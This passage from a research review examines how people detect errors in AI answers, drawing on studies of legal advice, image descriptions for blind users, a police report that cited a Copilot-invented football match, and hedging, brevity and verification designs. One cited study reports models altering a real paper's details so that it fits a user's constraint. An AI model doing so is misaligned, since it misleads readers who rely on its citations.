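People without a lawyer have fewer ways to check what a chatbot tells them. Liu and colleagues note that commercial databases can charge up to $100 per search. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) analysed 153 accounts posted on Reddit of people using AI for real legal problems. Most did not mention checking the AI's answers, though a minority compared several AI models or asked other Reddit users.

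The researchers conclude that people usually acted on the advice because it read like a lawyer's and reassured them. The accounts are weak evidence for this, since people may check advice without writing about it. The reassuring tone may also have mattered less than the lack of an affordable alternative.

For *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) surveyed 380 law students in India. Students who had met invented citations several times checked more often than those who had never met one (4.2 against 2.8 on a five-point scale). The researchers suggest that bad experiences teach students to check, but the cause could run the other way, because students who check more will discover more fakes.

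The same paper tested three AI systems on 60 questions about Indian contract law. Meta AI gave 19 wrong answers while rating its confidence at 9 or 10 out of 10, Perplexity gave nine such answers, and ChatGPT gave four. The prompt told the systems to answer as a senior judge and give a definite verdict, which probably made them sound surer than usual.

### Shorter AI advice that people preferred

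*Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024; presented at the CHI conference in 2025) compared legal advice from AI and from lawyers in three experiments with 288 people in total. GPT-4o and three UK lawyers answered the same 18 questions about traffic, planning and property law. In the first two experiments, each participant read nine answers from each source and rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on the advice.

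| Experiment | Participants | AI advice | Lawyers' advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, source hidden | 50 | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| First, source shown | 50 | 7.42 | 7.30 |
| Second, source hidden | 78 | 7.08 | 6.82 |

When the source was hidden, participants preferred the AI's advice by 0.3 to 0.5 points, and both differences were statistically significant. When they could see the source, the difference was not significant, because the lawyers' ratings rose more than the AI's. In the third experiment, 110 people were only slightly better than chance at telling the two kinds of advice apart (AUC 0.59).

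Participants preferred the AI's answers, which were shorter and harder to read than the lawyers'. The AI's answers averaged 124 words and the lawyers' averaged 170. On Lix, a readability scale on which higher scores mean harder text, the AI's answers averaged 72 and the lawyers' averaged 57.

This rules out the simplest claim about length, that people always find a longer answer more convincing. Length could still have an effect, because the answers also differed in author, tone and content. Steyvers and colleagues, whose experiment is a better test of length, found that people were more confident in long explanations. The two results are compatible if length makes an answer somewhat more convincing but other features can outweigh it.

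Schneiders and colleagues suggest that participants may have mistaken complicated language for good advice. The AI's assurance may be another reason. When asked about a landlord who had promised that a dog was allowed, the lawyer said one argument would be hard to make and explained when it might still work. When asked about a traffic ticket, the lawyer questioned the details and had to guess which law the ticket referred to, while the AI repeated the name of the law from the question and explained what the section prohibited. Some of the lawyers' advice was heavily hedged, and Wu and colleagues found that hedged answers changed people's beliefs less.

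The experiments can't show that people trusted wrong advice, because nobody assessed whether the answers were right. But the AI and the lawyers sometimes disagreed. One question came from someone whose council had rejected a coloured metal fence. The lawyer replied that a fence within the height limits needs no planning permission, whatever its colour or material, except in places such as conservation areas or at listed buildings. The AI advised following the council's instructions and cited section 106 of the Town and Country Planning Act 1990, which mainly concerns obligations developers take on in return for planning permission. If the lawyer was right, someone who followed the AI's advice might have given up a fence they were entitled to build.

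## Safety-critical uses: image descriptions for blind people and public safety decisions

Many blind people use AI models to describe photographs of things around them, from street signs to medicine bottles. In *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025) give examples of errors these models can make, such as reading "6mg" as "8mg", mistaking a cleaning product for shampoo or leaving out a warning label. A blind person often can't check the description against the label as a sighted person could, so image descriptions are a clear test of whether people notice one wrong detail among many correct ones.

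The correct details may even make the wrong one more believable. One man in the study by Chen and colleagues said he would hold it against a model if it called a square bottle round, because he could feel the shape. Touch is a good way to check the shape, but a model that gets the shape right can still misread the dose. Peripheral details were also a poor guide in the eyewitness experiments.

Leaving out details also has risks. In *Beyond Being Accurate* (Kim, Oskiper and colleagues, 2026), ten blind or low-vision people explored 3D models through descriptions read out by researchers playing an AI assistant. The descriptions gave participants a general impression of each object, but not enough to specify changes to it, partly because they didn't know which features to ask about. Similarly, someone who isn't told about a warning label has no reason to ask what it says.

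### Making a wrong caption fit

Blind people trusted computer-generated captions even before today's chatbots. MacLeod and colleagues (2017) found that blind people tended to assume captions of social media images were correct. When a caption didn't fit the post around it, people filled in details to reconcile the two. For example, someone who hears the caption "a man on a horse" on a post about a wedding might decide that the groom arrived on horseback. Captions at that time were usually one short sentence, so people can explain away an error even without a long description.

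People may also blame themselves for a model's errors. Sakib, Zhang and colleagues interviewed six blind or low-vision people about AI tools for *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026). One blamed wrong descriptions on poor lighting or holding the camera at the wrong distance, saying "garbage in, garbage out". Bad photographs do cause errors, so this is often a reasonable guess. But someone who can't see the photograph can't tell whether it or the model caused the error, and may go on trusting a model that makes mistakes with good photographs too.

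### Comparing nine descriptions

Some blind people run the same picture through several apps and look for disagreements. Chen and colleagues built a tool that does this automatically and tested it with 15 blind or low-vision people. They chose nine pictures that models were likely to describe inconsistently, including maps and charts, badly taken photographs and scenes that called for an opinion. Participants had four minutes per picture to point out claims that seemed wrong, speculative or opinionated. Each person judged three pictures in each of these formats:

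- a single AI description
- a list of nine descriptions, three each from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet
- a merged description with a summary of where the nine agreed and disagreed

A merged description might list a table top as marble (five of the nine descriptions), glass (three) or wood (one).

| | Single description | List of nine | Merged description and summary |
|---|---|---|---|
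| Claims flagged per picture | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| Correct flags, all participants | 18 | 69 | 91 |
| False alarms, all participants | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Perceived reliability, out of 7 | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

The middle rows leave out matters of opinion and irrelevant remarks. Participants flagged significantly more claims in both formats that showed variations than in a single description, and rated both formats as significantly less reliable.

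People's flags were at least as accurate as before, so their lower trust seems to be an improvement and not just suspicion of everything. In the middle rows, 78% of flags were correct with a single description and 88% with the merged version.

The fivefold rise in correct flags is harder to interpret, because nine descriptions contain more errors than a single description does. If each had one error of its own, someone who caught the same share of errors as before would flag nine times as many. A better test would count the errors people find in one particular description, with and without the other eight for comparison.

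The method also depends on the models making different mistakes. Participants gave inconsistency as their reason for about 95% of the claims they flagged in the two formats that showed variations. If all nine descriptions misread a dose the same way, there would be no inconsistency to notice, and the summary would list the wrong dose as a point of agreement. One participant in the study made the opposite mistake, flagging a correct statement about Romania on a map because only some of the models had mentioned it.

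When participants saw a single description, they flagged only 24 claims as doubtful, 13 because the description lacked detail and five because the wording was suggestive or uncertain. One participant thought a description of a bar chart was very reliable because it avoided words like "perhaps" and "sounded more factual", but it was among the descriptions with the most factual errors.

This looks like the shortcut that earlier experiments found in sighted readers, but the evidence is weaker because the researchers did not compare more and less detailed versions of the same description. Some of the complaints were also reasonable. One participant objected that a description of a medicine left out the dosage and ingredients, and without them even an accurate description isn't much use.

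People who are sceptical of AI image descriptions in general may still believe a particular one. Before the task, participants rated the reliability of AI image descriptions at 4.56 out of 7 on average. They then rated individual descriptions at 5.78, although the researchers had picked difficult pictures.

All but one of the 15 participants preferred variations to a single description, but 13 found the list of nine too much to process. A screen reader reads text aloud in order, so listeners had to remember earlier descriptions to notice a contradiction. The summary removed much of that work, and 11 participants ranked it first. But another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote the merged text, so it could introduce mistakes of its own.

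### Checking by memory, touch and barcode

Blind people also check descriptions against what they already know. In *SceneScout*, Jain, Findlater and Gleason (2025) tested a system that uses GPT-4o to describe street-level photographs so that blind people can explore a route before they travel. In the test, 72% of the descriptions were accurate, but many of the errors were plausible, such as a misread sign or an object in the wrong position.

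Ten employees of a large US technology company, nine of them totally blind, tried the system in one place they knew and one they didn't. Their average trust in the descriptions was 3.5 out of 5. One participant caught a wrong street name, "Figueroa Avenue", by going through the nearby streets from memory. Another received a description that wrongly reported audible pedestrian signals, and said they would not trust the system at all if its data was incorrect.

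People can check descriptions against memory only in familiar places, where they need the system less. Participants said they were more likely to preview a route in an unfamiliar area than in a familiar one (4.5 against 3.9 out of 5), though with ten people this difference is imprecise. In an unfamiliar area, they would have to check on arrival. The participant who caught the street name also said they would not trust a description of a pedestrian signal until they had touched the signal. Checking by touch would reveal a missing signal before they crossed, but only after they had chosen the route and walked to the junction.

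Participants could choose between short, medium and long descriptions. For routes, they preferred short and medium ones but wanted more precision about where things were. One asked for the number and angle of the kerb ramps at each corner of a junction. Such details could help someone cross safely if correct, but each would add a claim that the user could check only by going there.

The people interviewed by Sakib and colleagues said they took more care when an error could hurt them. One would not fully trust AI about medicine and would double-check, but didn't mind whether a can held Coke or Pepsi. They described several ways of checking:

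- scanning a product's barcode, then seeing whether the AI's description matches
- taking three or four photographs from different angles and looking for the same answer each time
- calling a sighted volunteer about documents or money when the AI behaves strangely

These checks protect against different errors. A barcode is independent of the image model, so a match is good evidence about the product, but it doesn't confirm the instructions a pharmacist has added for one patient. Taking more photographs helps with glare or a bad angle, but less with print that the model misreads every time. A volunteer can read the whole label, but an error that sounds normal gives the user no reason to call one.

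The interviews show what people say they do, not how many errors they catch. Six people are also too few to show how common these habits are.

### A football match that never took place

Public safety officials can usually check what an AI tells them, but they don't always. On 6 November 2025, Aston Villa played Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham without visiting fans. The city's safety advisory group, which includes the council and the police, had excluded them on the recommendation of West Midlands Police. A police document prepared for the group cited an earlier match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham United that had never taken place.

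The false match came from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. In a letter to MPs, the force's chief constable traced how it spread (Guildford, 2026). Other events in the table come from *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by MPs on the Home Affairs Committee.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5 September | An intelligence manager used Copilot to research Maccabi's last match in the UK and emailed the result to the commander planning the operation |
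| 17 September | The intelligence manager repeated it at a meeting of senior officers |
| 10 October | Another commander wrote to the advisory group's chair about disorder at a Maccabi match in Amsterdam, using some information from an AI search |
| 16 October | The group decided to exclude the fans |
| 24 October | The group reconsidered the risks, with a new police document that included the false match |

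Guildford had twice denied to MPs that AI was the source. In December he blamed "social media scraping", and in January he said the information came from a Google search. The committee concluded that he had not been told about Copilot and had not intentionally misled MPs. The force's officers were still barred from using Copilot in March 2026, according to Police Oracle's *Police chief 'absolutely determined' to learn lessons from Maccabi away fans ban* (2026).

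The false match probably had little direct influence on the original ban. Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*, a letter from the chief inspector of constabulary, lists it among the errors in the document of 24 October, eight days after the decision. The IOPC, the police complaints watchdog, said in August 2026 that this document "underpinned" the ban, which is hard to reconcile with those dates unless the watchdog meant the decision to keep the ban. But Cooke notes that the commanders would have had the inaccuracies in mind when they made their recommendation, and they had received the false match weeks earlier.

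Other AI errors may have mattered more. The Home Affairs Committee called the police's view of events in Amsterdam the "tipping point", and found that some key police claims about those events also came from Copilot. Some of this material was in the letter of 10 October, written before the group made its decision. The committee's report doesn't separate all the AI's errors from those that officers made themselves, so it can't show how much the AI contributed to the ban.

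The IOPC is investigating Guildford, three other officers and a member of staff. It alleges that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. It has not yet decided whether anyone has a case to answer.

### What the exact date can explain

The police document named an opponent, a competition, a stage and a date (9 November 2023) for the supposed match, which made the error easy to expose. Lord Mann, the government's adviser on antisemitism, told MPs that West Ham had played the Greek club Olympiacos that day, The JC reports. He also said that a proper intelligence report would have involved asking London's police how the visiting fans had behaved, which would have revealed that there was no match. Yet the claim had gone uncorrected through an email, a planning meeting and a formal document over seven weeks.

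It is much harder to show that the details made officers believe the claim. None of them saw a vaguer version, and the official accounts don't attribute their belief to the date or the competition. The advisory group read about the match in a single sentence, so a long AI answer can't explain why its members accepted it. The members also got the claim from the police rather than a chatbot, and may have assumed somebody had checked it.

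The official reports give other explanations. The committee found that the force failed to do "even basic due diligence". Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had affected the force's assessment, meaning that officers too readily accepted information that fitted their view of the fans.

False details from people also went uncaught. The same document stated that 5,000 Dutch police had been deployed in Amsterdam, a figure Guildford later called a "professional assumption". Dutch commanders told Cooke's inspectors that they had deployed 1,200 and had mentioned 5,000 for a match in Paris. The police case therefore shows that a specific AI error can pass through several professionals unchecked, but it doesn't show that they would have caught a vaguer one.

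### Aviation, industry and emergency response

No published controlled experiments appear to have tested the effect of detail in wrong AI answers in aviation, industrial operation or emergency response. Early aviation research on automation bias tested automated alerts and recommendations, not written answers of different lengths.

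## Shorter answers and stated uncertainty

Developers can change an answer before anyone reads it by having the model write less, use less confident wording, mark uncertain parts or decline to answer. Each remedy weakens a different part of the argument and has a drawback.

### What a shorter answer leaves out

A shorter answer should contain fewer errors, because every added claim could be wrong, and should be less convincing, because readers believe detailed answers more. The first effect is easier to estimate. If the number of claims grows in proportion to the number of words, the accuracy rates that Zhao and colleagues measured imply that cutting a biography written by GPT-4o from 500 words to 100 removes about 88% of the false claims, but also 79% of the true ones. Errors fall mainly because the answer contains fewer claims overall.

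Leaving out details may not matter in a biography, but in a medical answer the missing text could be a warning. *WHBench* (2026) tested 22 models on women's health questions. Depending on the model, between 18.4% and 94.3% of answers showed awareness of contraindications, which are reasons a patient should not have a treatment. These figures don't compare answers of different lengths, but they show that some models already leave out such warnings. A tight word limit would leave even less room for them. However short it is, an answer about methotrexate should include the words "once a week, never daily".

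Readers may judge an answer without an explanation at least as well as a long one. In an exploratory result from Marusich and colleagues, people were best at telling right predictions from wrong ones when they saw no explanation. Readers lose more from a short answer when they could have checked the reasons, as the students answering law school admission questions could.

### Brief answers to questions with a false premise

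The main evidence that brevity can cause errors comes from *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025), a set of safety tests that asked 17 models 876 questions based on satirical stories. One question asked which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if the National Rally won the elections. A good answer would have rejected the story, but an example of a bad answer named Italy and described a confidential agreement between the French and Italian leaders.

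Some prompts included an instruction to answer briefly or "in a few words", and others set no limit. The brief prompts made 11 of the 17 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, significantly worse at rejecting false stories, by up to 20%. The other six, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, showed no significant change.

Each model apparently answered about half the questions with a brief prompt and the other half without one, so the comparison is valid only if the two halves were equally hard. The result also applies only to questions based on a falsehood. Zhao and colleagues found that shorter answers were more accurate on ordinary topics.

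Dora (2025), in *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*, suggests that models asked to be brief lack the space to explain what is wrong with a question. Lack of space can't be the whole explanation, because a model can say "No such plan exists" in four words. A request for a short answer may also imply that an answer exists. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) reports that routine task requests can stop models from correcting false premises. One example is a request to discuss the controversy when OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2019, although GPT-4 came out in 2023.

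Other restrictions can have a similar effect. *Distortion Instead of Hallucination* (2026) asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash for computer science references from journals only, although the field publishes much of its work at conferences. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models broke the rule 66% to 75% of the time by listing conference papers. With reasoning, they broke it 13% to 26% of the time, but 11% to 13% of the time they altered a real paper's details to make it fit. A prompt asking for brevity might do less harm if it also told the model to point out any mistake in the question. None of the English brevity prompts in *Phare* did so.

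Newer results suggest that the effect of brevity depends on the model. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) used standard test questions with right answers. The same instruction to be brief shortened large models' answers by 60%, from a median of 197 tokens to 78, but small models' answers by only 15%. Brevity could also change which models did best, as the paper's title indicates. Giskard, the company behind *Phare*, reported in December 2025 that newer models were not consistently better at avoiding hallucinations, so the problem with brief prompts may not have gone away by itself.

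### "I'm not sure" and "It's not clear"

Hedging could help if readers believe confident answers more. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested this idea on 404 people in the United States. Some of the same researchers later ran the experiment on explanations and sources discussed above. In the hedging study, participants answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could search the web. Three groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right about four questions and wrong about four.

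One of these groups saw no hedges. In the other two, a random half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems...").

| Group | Gave the same answer as the AI | Correct answers | Willingness to use the AI, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
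| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | – |

First-person hedges such as "I'm not sure" made a significant difference on all three measures, while impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear" made no significant difference on any. But the two kinds did not differ significantly from each other in agreement or accuracy, so this is only weak evidence that first-person hedges work better. They did differ in how willing people were to use the system again, so a company that adds first-person hedges may lose users to a competitor whose system sounds more confident.

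Random hedges helped even though they gave no information about which answers were wrong. An exploratory analysis shows where people became more careful.

| Answers | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Group without hedges | 88.5% | 67.0% |
| First-person group, answers without a hedge | 92.2% | 56.4% |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 89.2% | 48.0% |
| Impersonal group, answers without a hedge | 94.8% | 67.2% |
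| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 83.1% | 52.0% |

The most likely explanation is that hedges sent people to other sources. Participants in the first-person group reported doing their own web searches for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. Participants in the study by Steyvers and colleagues could not consult other sources, and "I am not sure" did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones when it was unrelated to accuracy. First-person hedges may also have made people more wary of the whole system, since the first-person group accepted fewer wrong answers even when those answers had no hedge.

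Participants who saw no AI answers were the most accurate, because the AI was wrong half the time. With a more accurate system, hedging at random would cast doubt on more correct answers and fewer wrong ones.

Developers also can't be sure how readers will interpret a particular phrase. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, reliance varied even between three phrases that mean much the same thing. People relied on 52% of answers that began "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% of those that began "I'm fairly sure it's" and 80% of those that began "I'm pretty certain it's". Some of this variation is probably chance.

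### Why it matters which claims are hedged

Suppose an answer contains 20 claims, four of them false. The model assigns low confidence to six of the 20, including three of the false ones. A reader has time to check six claims and starts with any hedged ones.

| What the model hedges | Hedged claims that are true | Other claims that are true | False claims found in six checks, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
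| Nothing | – | 80% | 1.2 |
| Every claim | 80% | – | 1.2 |
| The six doubtful claims | 50% | 93% | 3 |

If a model hedges every claim, the reader can't tell which ones to doubt, because true and false claims carry the hedge equally often. Suppose instead that an answer makes 20 claims, four of them false, and the model hedges only the doubtful ones, which turn out to be three of the false claims and three of the true ones. False claims are then four times as likely as true ones to carry a hedge, and a hedged claim has a 50% chance of being false, up from 20% for all claims.

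The example's assumptions about the model are fairly realistic. A reader who accepted every unhedged claim and rejected every hedged one would have an AUC of 0.78, about the same as the models' own probabilities in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues. Their simulation suggested that matching the wording of answers to those probabilities would also help readers judge the answers.

### Confidence labels that fit the answer

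Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, tested what happens when an AI's confidence labels fit its answers and when they don't. In the study, 184 people answered 20 logic puzzles. They answered each puzzle alone, then saw a simulated AI's advice, labelled as high, moderate or low confidence, and could change their answer. The advice was right for ten of the 20 puzzles.

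For eight puzzles, the confidence label matched the quality of the advice, showing high confidence when the advice was right or slight confidence when it was wrong. For seven the reverse was true, and for the remaining five the label showed moderate confidence. Advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points when the label matched its quality and by only 2 points when it did not.

Unsuitable labels led some people to accept wrong advice and others to reject right advice. People whose first answer was right were more likely to abandon it for wrong advice when the AI was highly confident, although most still kept it. People whose first answer was wrong usually accepted right advice from a highly confident AI but usually rejected it from a slightly confident one.

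Calibration normally describes a system's record over many answers, but here the researchers classified each piece of advice as calibrated or miscalibrated, and every participant saw both kinds. Of the 15 puzzles with a high or low confidence label, the label matched whether the advice was correct on eight, hardly better than chance. The labels influenced participants even though they were almost useless overall as a guide to accuracy.

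Fregosi and colleagues suggest that people sensed when a label was wrong, since they rated suitably labelled advice as slightly more useful than unsuitably labelled advice (2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale). The label itself affected these ratings more, with highly confident advice rated 2.48 and slightly confident advice 1.87. Because everyone saw the same advice and label on each puzzle, differences between the puzzles may also partly explain the ratings and the gains in accuracy.

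### Marking doubtful words and steps

Marking the doubtful parts of an answer targets two other premises: that readers believe wrong answers as readily as right ones, and that they don't check enough. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested this in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* with 192 people and eight medical questions, half of which the AI answered wrongly. One group saw only the answers. Each of the other groups also saw one kind of marking: a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading on the words where the model's uncertainty was highest.

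| Uncertainty shown for | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| The whole answer | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| Each step | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Individual words | 89% | 57% | 65% |

None of the displays improved accuracy or made people significantly better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Marking individual words made people agree with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. Scores for each step discouraged checking. People who saw them clicked on links for 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group without scores, and searched the web less. They may have treated the scores as a substitute for checking.

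This is a fair test of ordinary confidence scores, which are often too high, but not of accurate ones. The shading reflected the probability the model assigned to each word, which differs from its confidence in a fact. A model may split the probability between "doctor" and "physician" but assign a high probability to a wrong dose. Marking whole claims, as in the example with 20 claims, might work better if the model's confidence scores were accurate.

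### Guessing, asking and declining

Having models decline to answer is meant to stop them from adding detail they can't support. This works well only if they can tell when they are likely to be wrong, and the evidence on whether they can is mixed.

How confident a model sounds is still a poor sign of whether its answer is correct. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) tested five current open-weight models on questions missing information needed to answer them, such as who the question was about. The models asked for clarification in about a third of cases and otherwise guessed. Their guesses were less accurate than their answers to complete questions but sounded just as confident.

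Asking a model the same question twice can reveal doubt that a reader of a single answer would not see. In the tests by Kalai and colleagues described earlier, four leading models of 2025 declined to answer whenever their two answers disagreed. This withheld about two to four wrong answers for every right one. GPT-5's accuracy on the questions it still answered rose from about 53% to 75%.

Refusing to answer prevents an error completely, while a hedged answer can still mislead some readers who ignore the hedge. But a refusal gives the reader nothing to check, and someone who urgently needs an answer may turn to a worse source. For a patient asking about a dose, a hedged answer is more useful if they can call a pharmacist, but a refusal is safer if they would take the dose despite the hedge.

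### When a careful answer is wrong

These remedies could make the remaining errors more convincing. In the example with 20 claims, hedging the doubtful ones leaves one false claim unhedged. A reader who understands the hedges should now be 93% confident in that claim, up from 80%. If the reader uses all six checks on hedged claims, they will miss it, whereas six random checks would have a 30% chance of catching it.

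Some evidence suggests that people take an answer without a hedge as confident. One participant in the 2024 study by Kim and colleagues usually assumed that the AI was right when it seemed confident. Overall, though, the effect was small or absent. People who saw impersonal hedges on some answers agreed with 84.7% of the answers without one, compared with 80.9% in the group that never saw hedges, but the two groups accepted almost the same share of those that were wrong (67.2% and 67.0%).

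In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, plain, neutral wording was the most persuasive tone, so toning down an overconfident answer won't necessarily make readers doubt it.

Readers are mostly right to place more trust in a well-calibrated system. A reader who accepts only the unhedged claims, rather than all 20, accepts one false claim instead of four but misses three true ones. That is better unless the unhedged error is the one that matters most. If a model hedges the year of a trial and the size of its effect but states the wrong dose plainly, the hedges draw the reader's attention to harmless errors and away from the dangerous one.

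## Verification prompts and other checks

Even a carefully worded answer can contain a wrong dose, so somebody has to check it. Prompts that ask readers to verify an answer fail when readers ignore them or lack the knowledge to judge the answer. Prompts that ask a model to check its own answer fail when the model repeats its mistake or rejects something true.

### A traffic light for physicians

Qazi and colleagues, who had earlier measured how far a chatbot's errors mislead AI-trained physicians, tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, released in June 2026. Seventy-two AI-trained physicians worked through six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-5.1 on each. The researchers had planted clinically significant errors in the advice for three of the cases. The control group saw only the advice. The other group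 also saw two prompts:

- ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark (a standard test), to set expectations
- an accuracy rating for the advice on that particular case, with a traffic light

Reviewers scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. The group with the prompts scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

Physicians saw the average of ratings from three language models from different families. Suppose the models rate a plan with a wrong dose at 20%, 30% and 40%. The average is 30%, a clear warning. If they rate it at 90%, 90% and 15%, the average is 65%, which looks like mild doubt even though one model has detected the error. If all three make the same mistake as ChatGPT, the average will be high, and a physician may trust the wrong dose more than they would without a rating.

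The trial can't show which prompt helped, because the same physicians saw both. The benchmark figure doesn't identify which cases contain errors, so it could only make physicians more or less trusting overall. The case rating could direct them to the bad advice, so it is the more likely cause of the improvement. A trial with four groups (neither prompt, each one alone, and both) would show which prompt helped.

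The overall score also combines cases with sound advice and cases with faulty advice. If the whole gain came from the three cases with planted errors, scores on those cases rose by about 15 points. But the same average could come from a larger gain on those three cases and a loss on the others, if some physicians rejected good advice that had received a low rating.

### Disclaimers, highlighted words and withheld answers

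Most chatbots use a much simpler prompt, a standing reminder to check the answer. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared such a reminder with two more elaborate designs. They gave 400 people in the United States two logic questions from the law school admission test and two photographs of jars, in which participants had to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans. Participants answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers chose the advice so that it was often wrong. It came in one of four forms:

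- an answer with an explanation
- the same, with a disclaimer reminding people to verify it
- the same, with the words to which the model had assigned low probability highlighted in red or pink
- an explanation that left out the final answer, so that people had to work it out

The table covers the logic questions on which the advice differed from the participant's first answer.

| Form of advice | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Gap |
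|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and explanation | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| With the answer withheld | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

Highlighting words and withholding the answer both significantly reduced acceptance of wrong advice. They seem to have reduced acceptance of right advice too, though those drops could be due to chance. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio of right to wrong advice followed.

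This result is surprising because the disclaimer was the same on every answer, and the researchers had asked participants not to consult other sources, so they had no way to act on it. The disclaimer may have prompted them to reread the question, which in a logic test contains everything needed to find the answer. Rereading would not help a patient who asks about a methotrexate dose, because the question doesn't contain the information needed to check the answer.

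The result is also fragile. The improvement was barely statistically significant, it was one of many comparisons, and it did not appear in the jar task. None of the designs significantly changed the accuracy of people's final answers in either task.

In the jar task, withholding the answer meant leaving out the last step of the calculation. Of the participants who saw this incomplete advice, 57% moved towards it when it was bad, compared with 85% of the control group. They also moved towards good advice less often (67% compared with 91%). Some may have skipped the arithmetic and kept their own estimate. Relative to the time spent on the original question, this group also spent nearly twice as long on the advice as the control group did.

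Participants judged their own checking poorly. On the logic questions, their confidence rose more when they chose wrongly between their own answer and the AI's than when they chose correctly. The group with the disclaimer did better in one respect, gaining less confidence from following wrong advice than from right advice.

The experiment took most people less than ten minutes, so it can't show whether a disclaimer still works after months of use. Bo and colleagues expect that people may learn to ignore it, as hospital staff do with frequent false alarms.

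### Deciding before seeing the advice

All of those participants, including the control group, had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, which is itself a long-established check. Medicine and aviation use checklists and deliberate pauses to interrupt quick judgements, and researchers call such measures cognitive forcing functions.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI misidentified that ingredient in a quarter of the questions. In the three forcing designs, people had to decide before seeing the advice, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it. Other participants saw the advice and an explanation immediately, or had no AI.

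| | Advice shown immediately | Forcing designs | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI to the wrong ingredient | 64% | 48% | – |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 56% | 57% | 42% |

The forcing designs prevented some errors, but people with no AI still did much better on the questions that the AI got wrong. Overall accuracy barely changed, so the designs must also have caused some errors. The figures imply that when the AI was right, people found the right ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw the advice immediately and 67% with a forcing design.

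These results pool the three designs, which did not differ significantly, so they don't show that deciding first works better than a delay. People also tended to do worst when given wrong advice by the systems they liked and trusted most, which is a problem for a company that wants to keep its users. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can increase mental effort and harm performance.

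Deciding on an answer before seeing the AI's is most useful to someone whose first answer is reasonable. The control group in Bo and colleagues' study decided first and still followed more than half of the wrong advice, perhaps because the questions were hard and only 36% of first answers were right. Someone who has never heard of methotrexate would have only a guess to compare with the chatbot's answer.

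### Evidence beside every claim

An interface can make checking easier by showing the evidence for each claim instead of telling readers to check. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built a system that splits an AI answer into separate claims and matches each to claims and evidence in the source papers. It marks claims that the papers don't support and lists relevant points that the answer leaves out.

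In a test of PaperTrail, 26 people in research roles at NASA each edited two AI-written drafts about Mars exploration, each about 300 words long. They used PaperTrail for one draft and an ordinary interface for the other, where clicking on a sentence brought up the source passage.

| | Ordinary interface | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI, out of 7 | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Share of the draft left unchanged | 0.73 | 0.75 |
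| Confidence in the edited text, out of 7 | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 |

With PaperTrail, trust and usability fell significantly, but the amount of editing and participants' confidence did not change significantly. Measuring only trust would have suggested that PaperTrail made people more careful.

The researchers suggested about 20 minutes per task, and more than half the participants named this limit as an obstacle. One wrote that it had made them depend on the AI more. The system was also slow, and its panels showed only a few lines at a time on a small screen.

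However, the amount of editing is a crude measure of checking. Someone who checks a draft and finds it accurate will leave it alone, and a serious error can be fixed by changing one word, such as "once a day" to "once a week" in a 300-word answer about methotrexate. So although people in the experiment did not rewrite more, they may have caught more errors. Researchers could test this by planting errors in the drafts and counting how many remained.

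Evidence displays depend on software that can also make mistakes. When Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested their method of extracting claims on two sets of scientific texts, it recovered 62% of the reference claims in one and 88% in the other. The reference lists were imperfect, but an interface can't flag a claim its software missed.

### How a model checks its own draft

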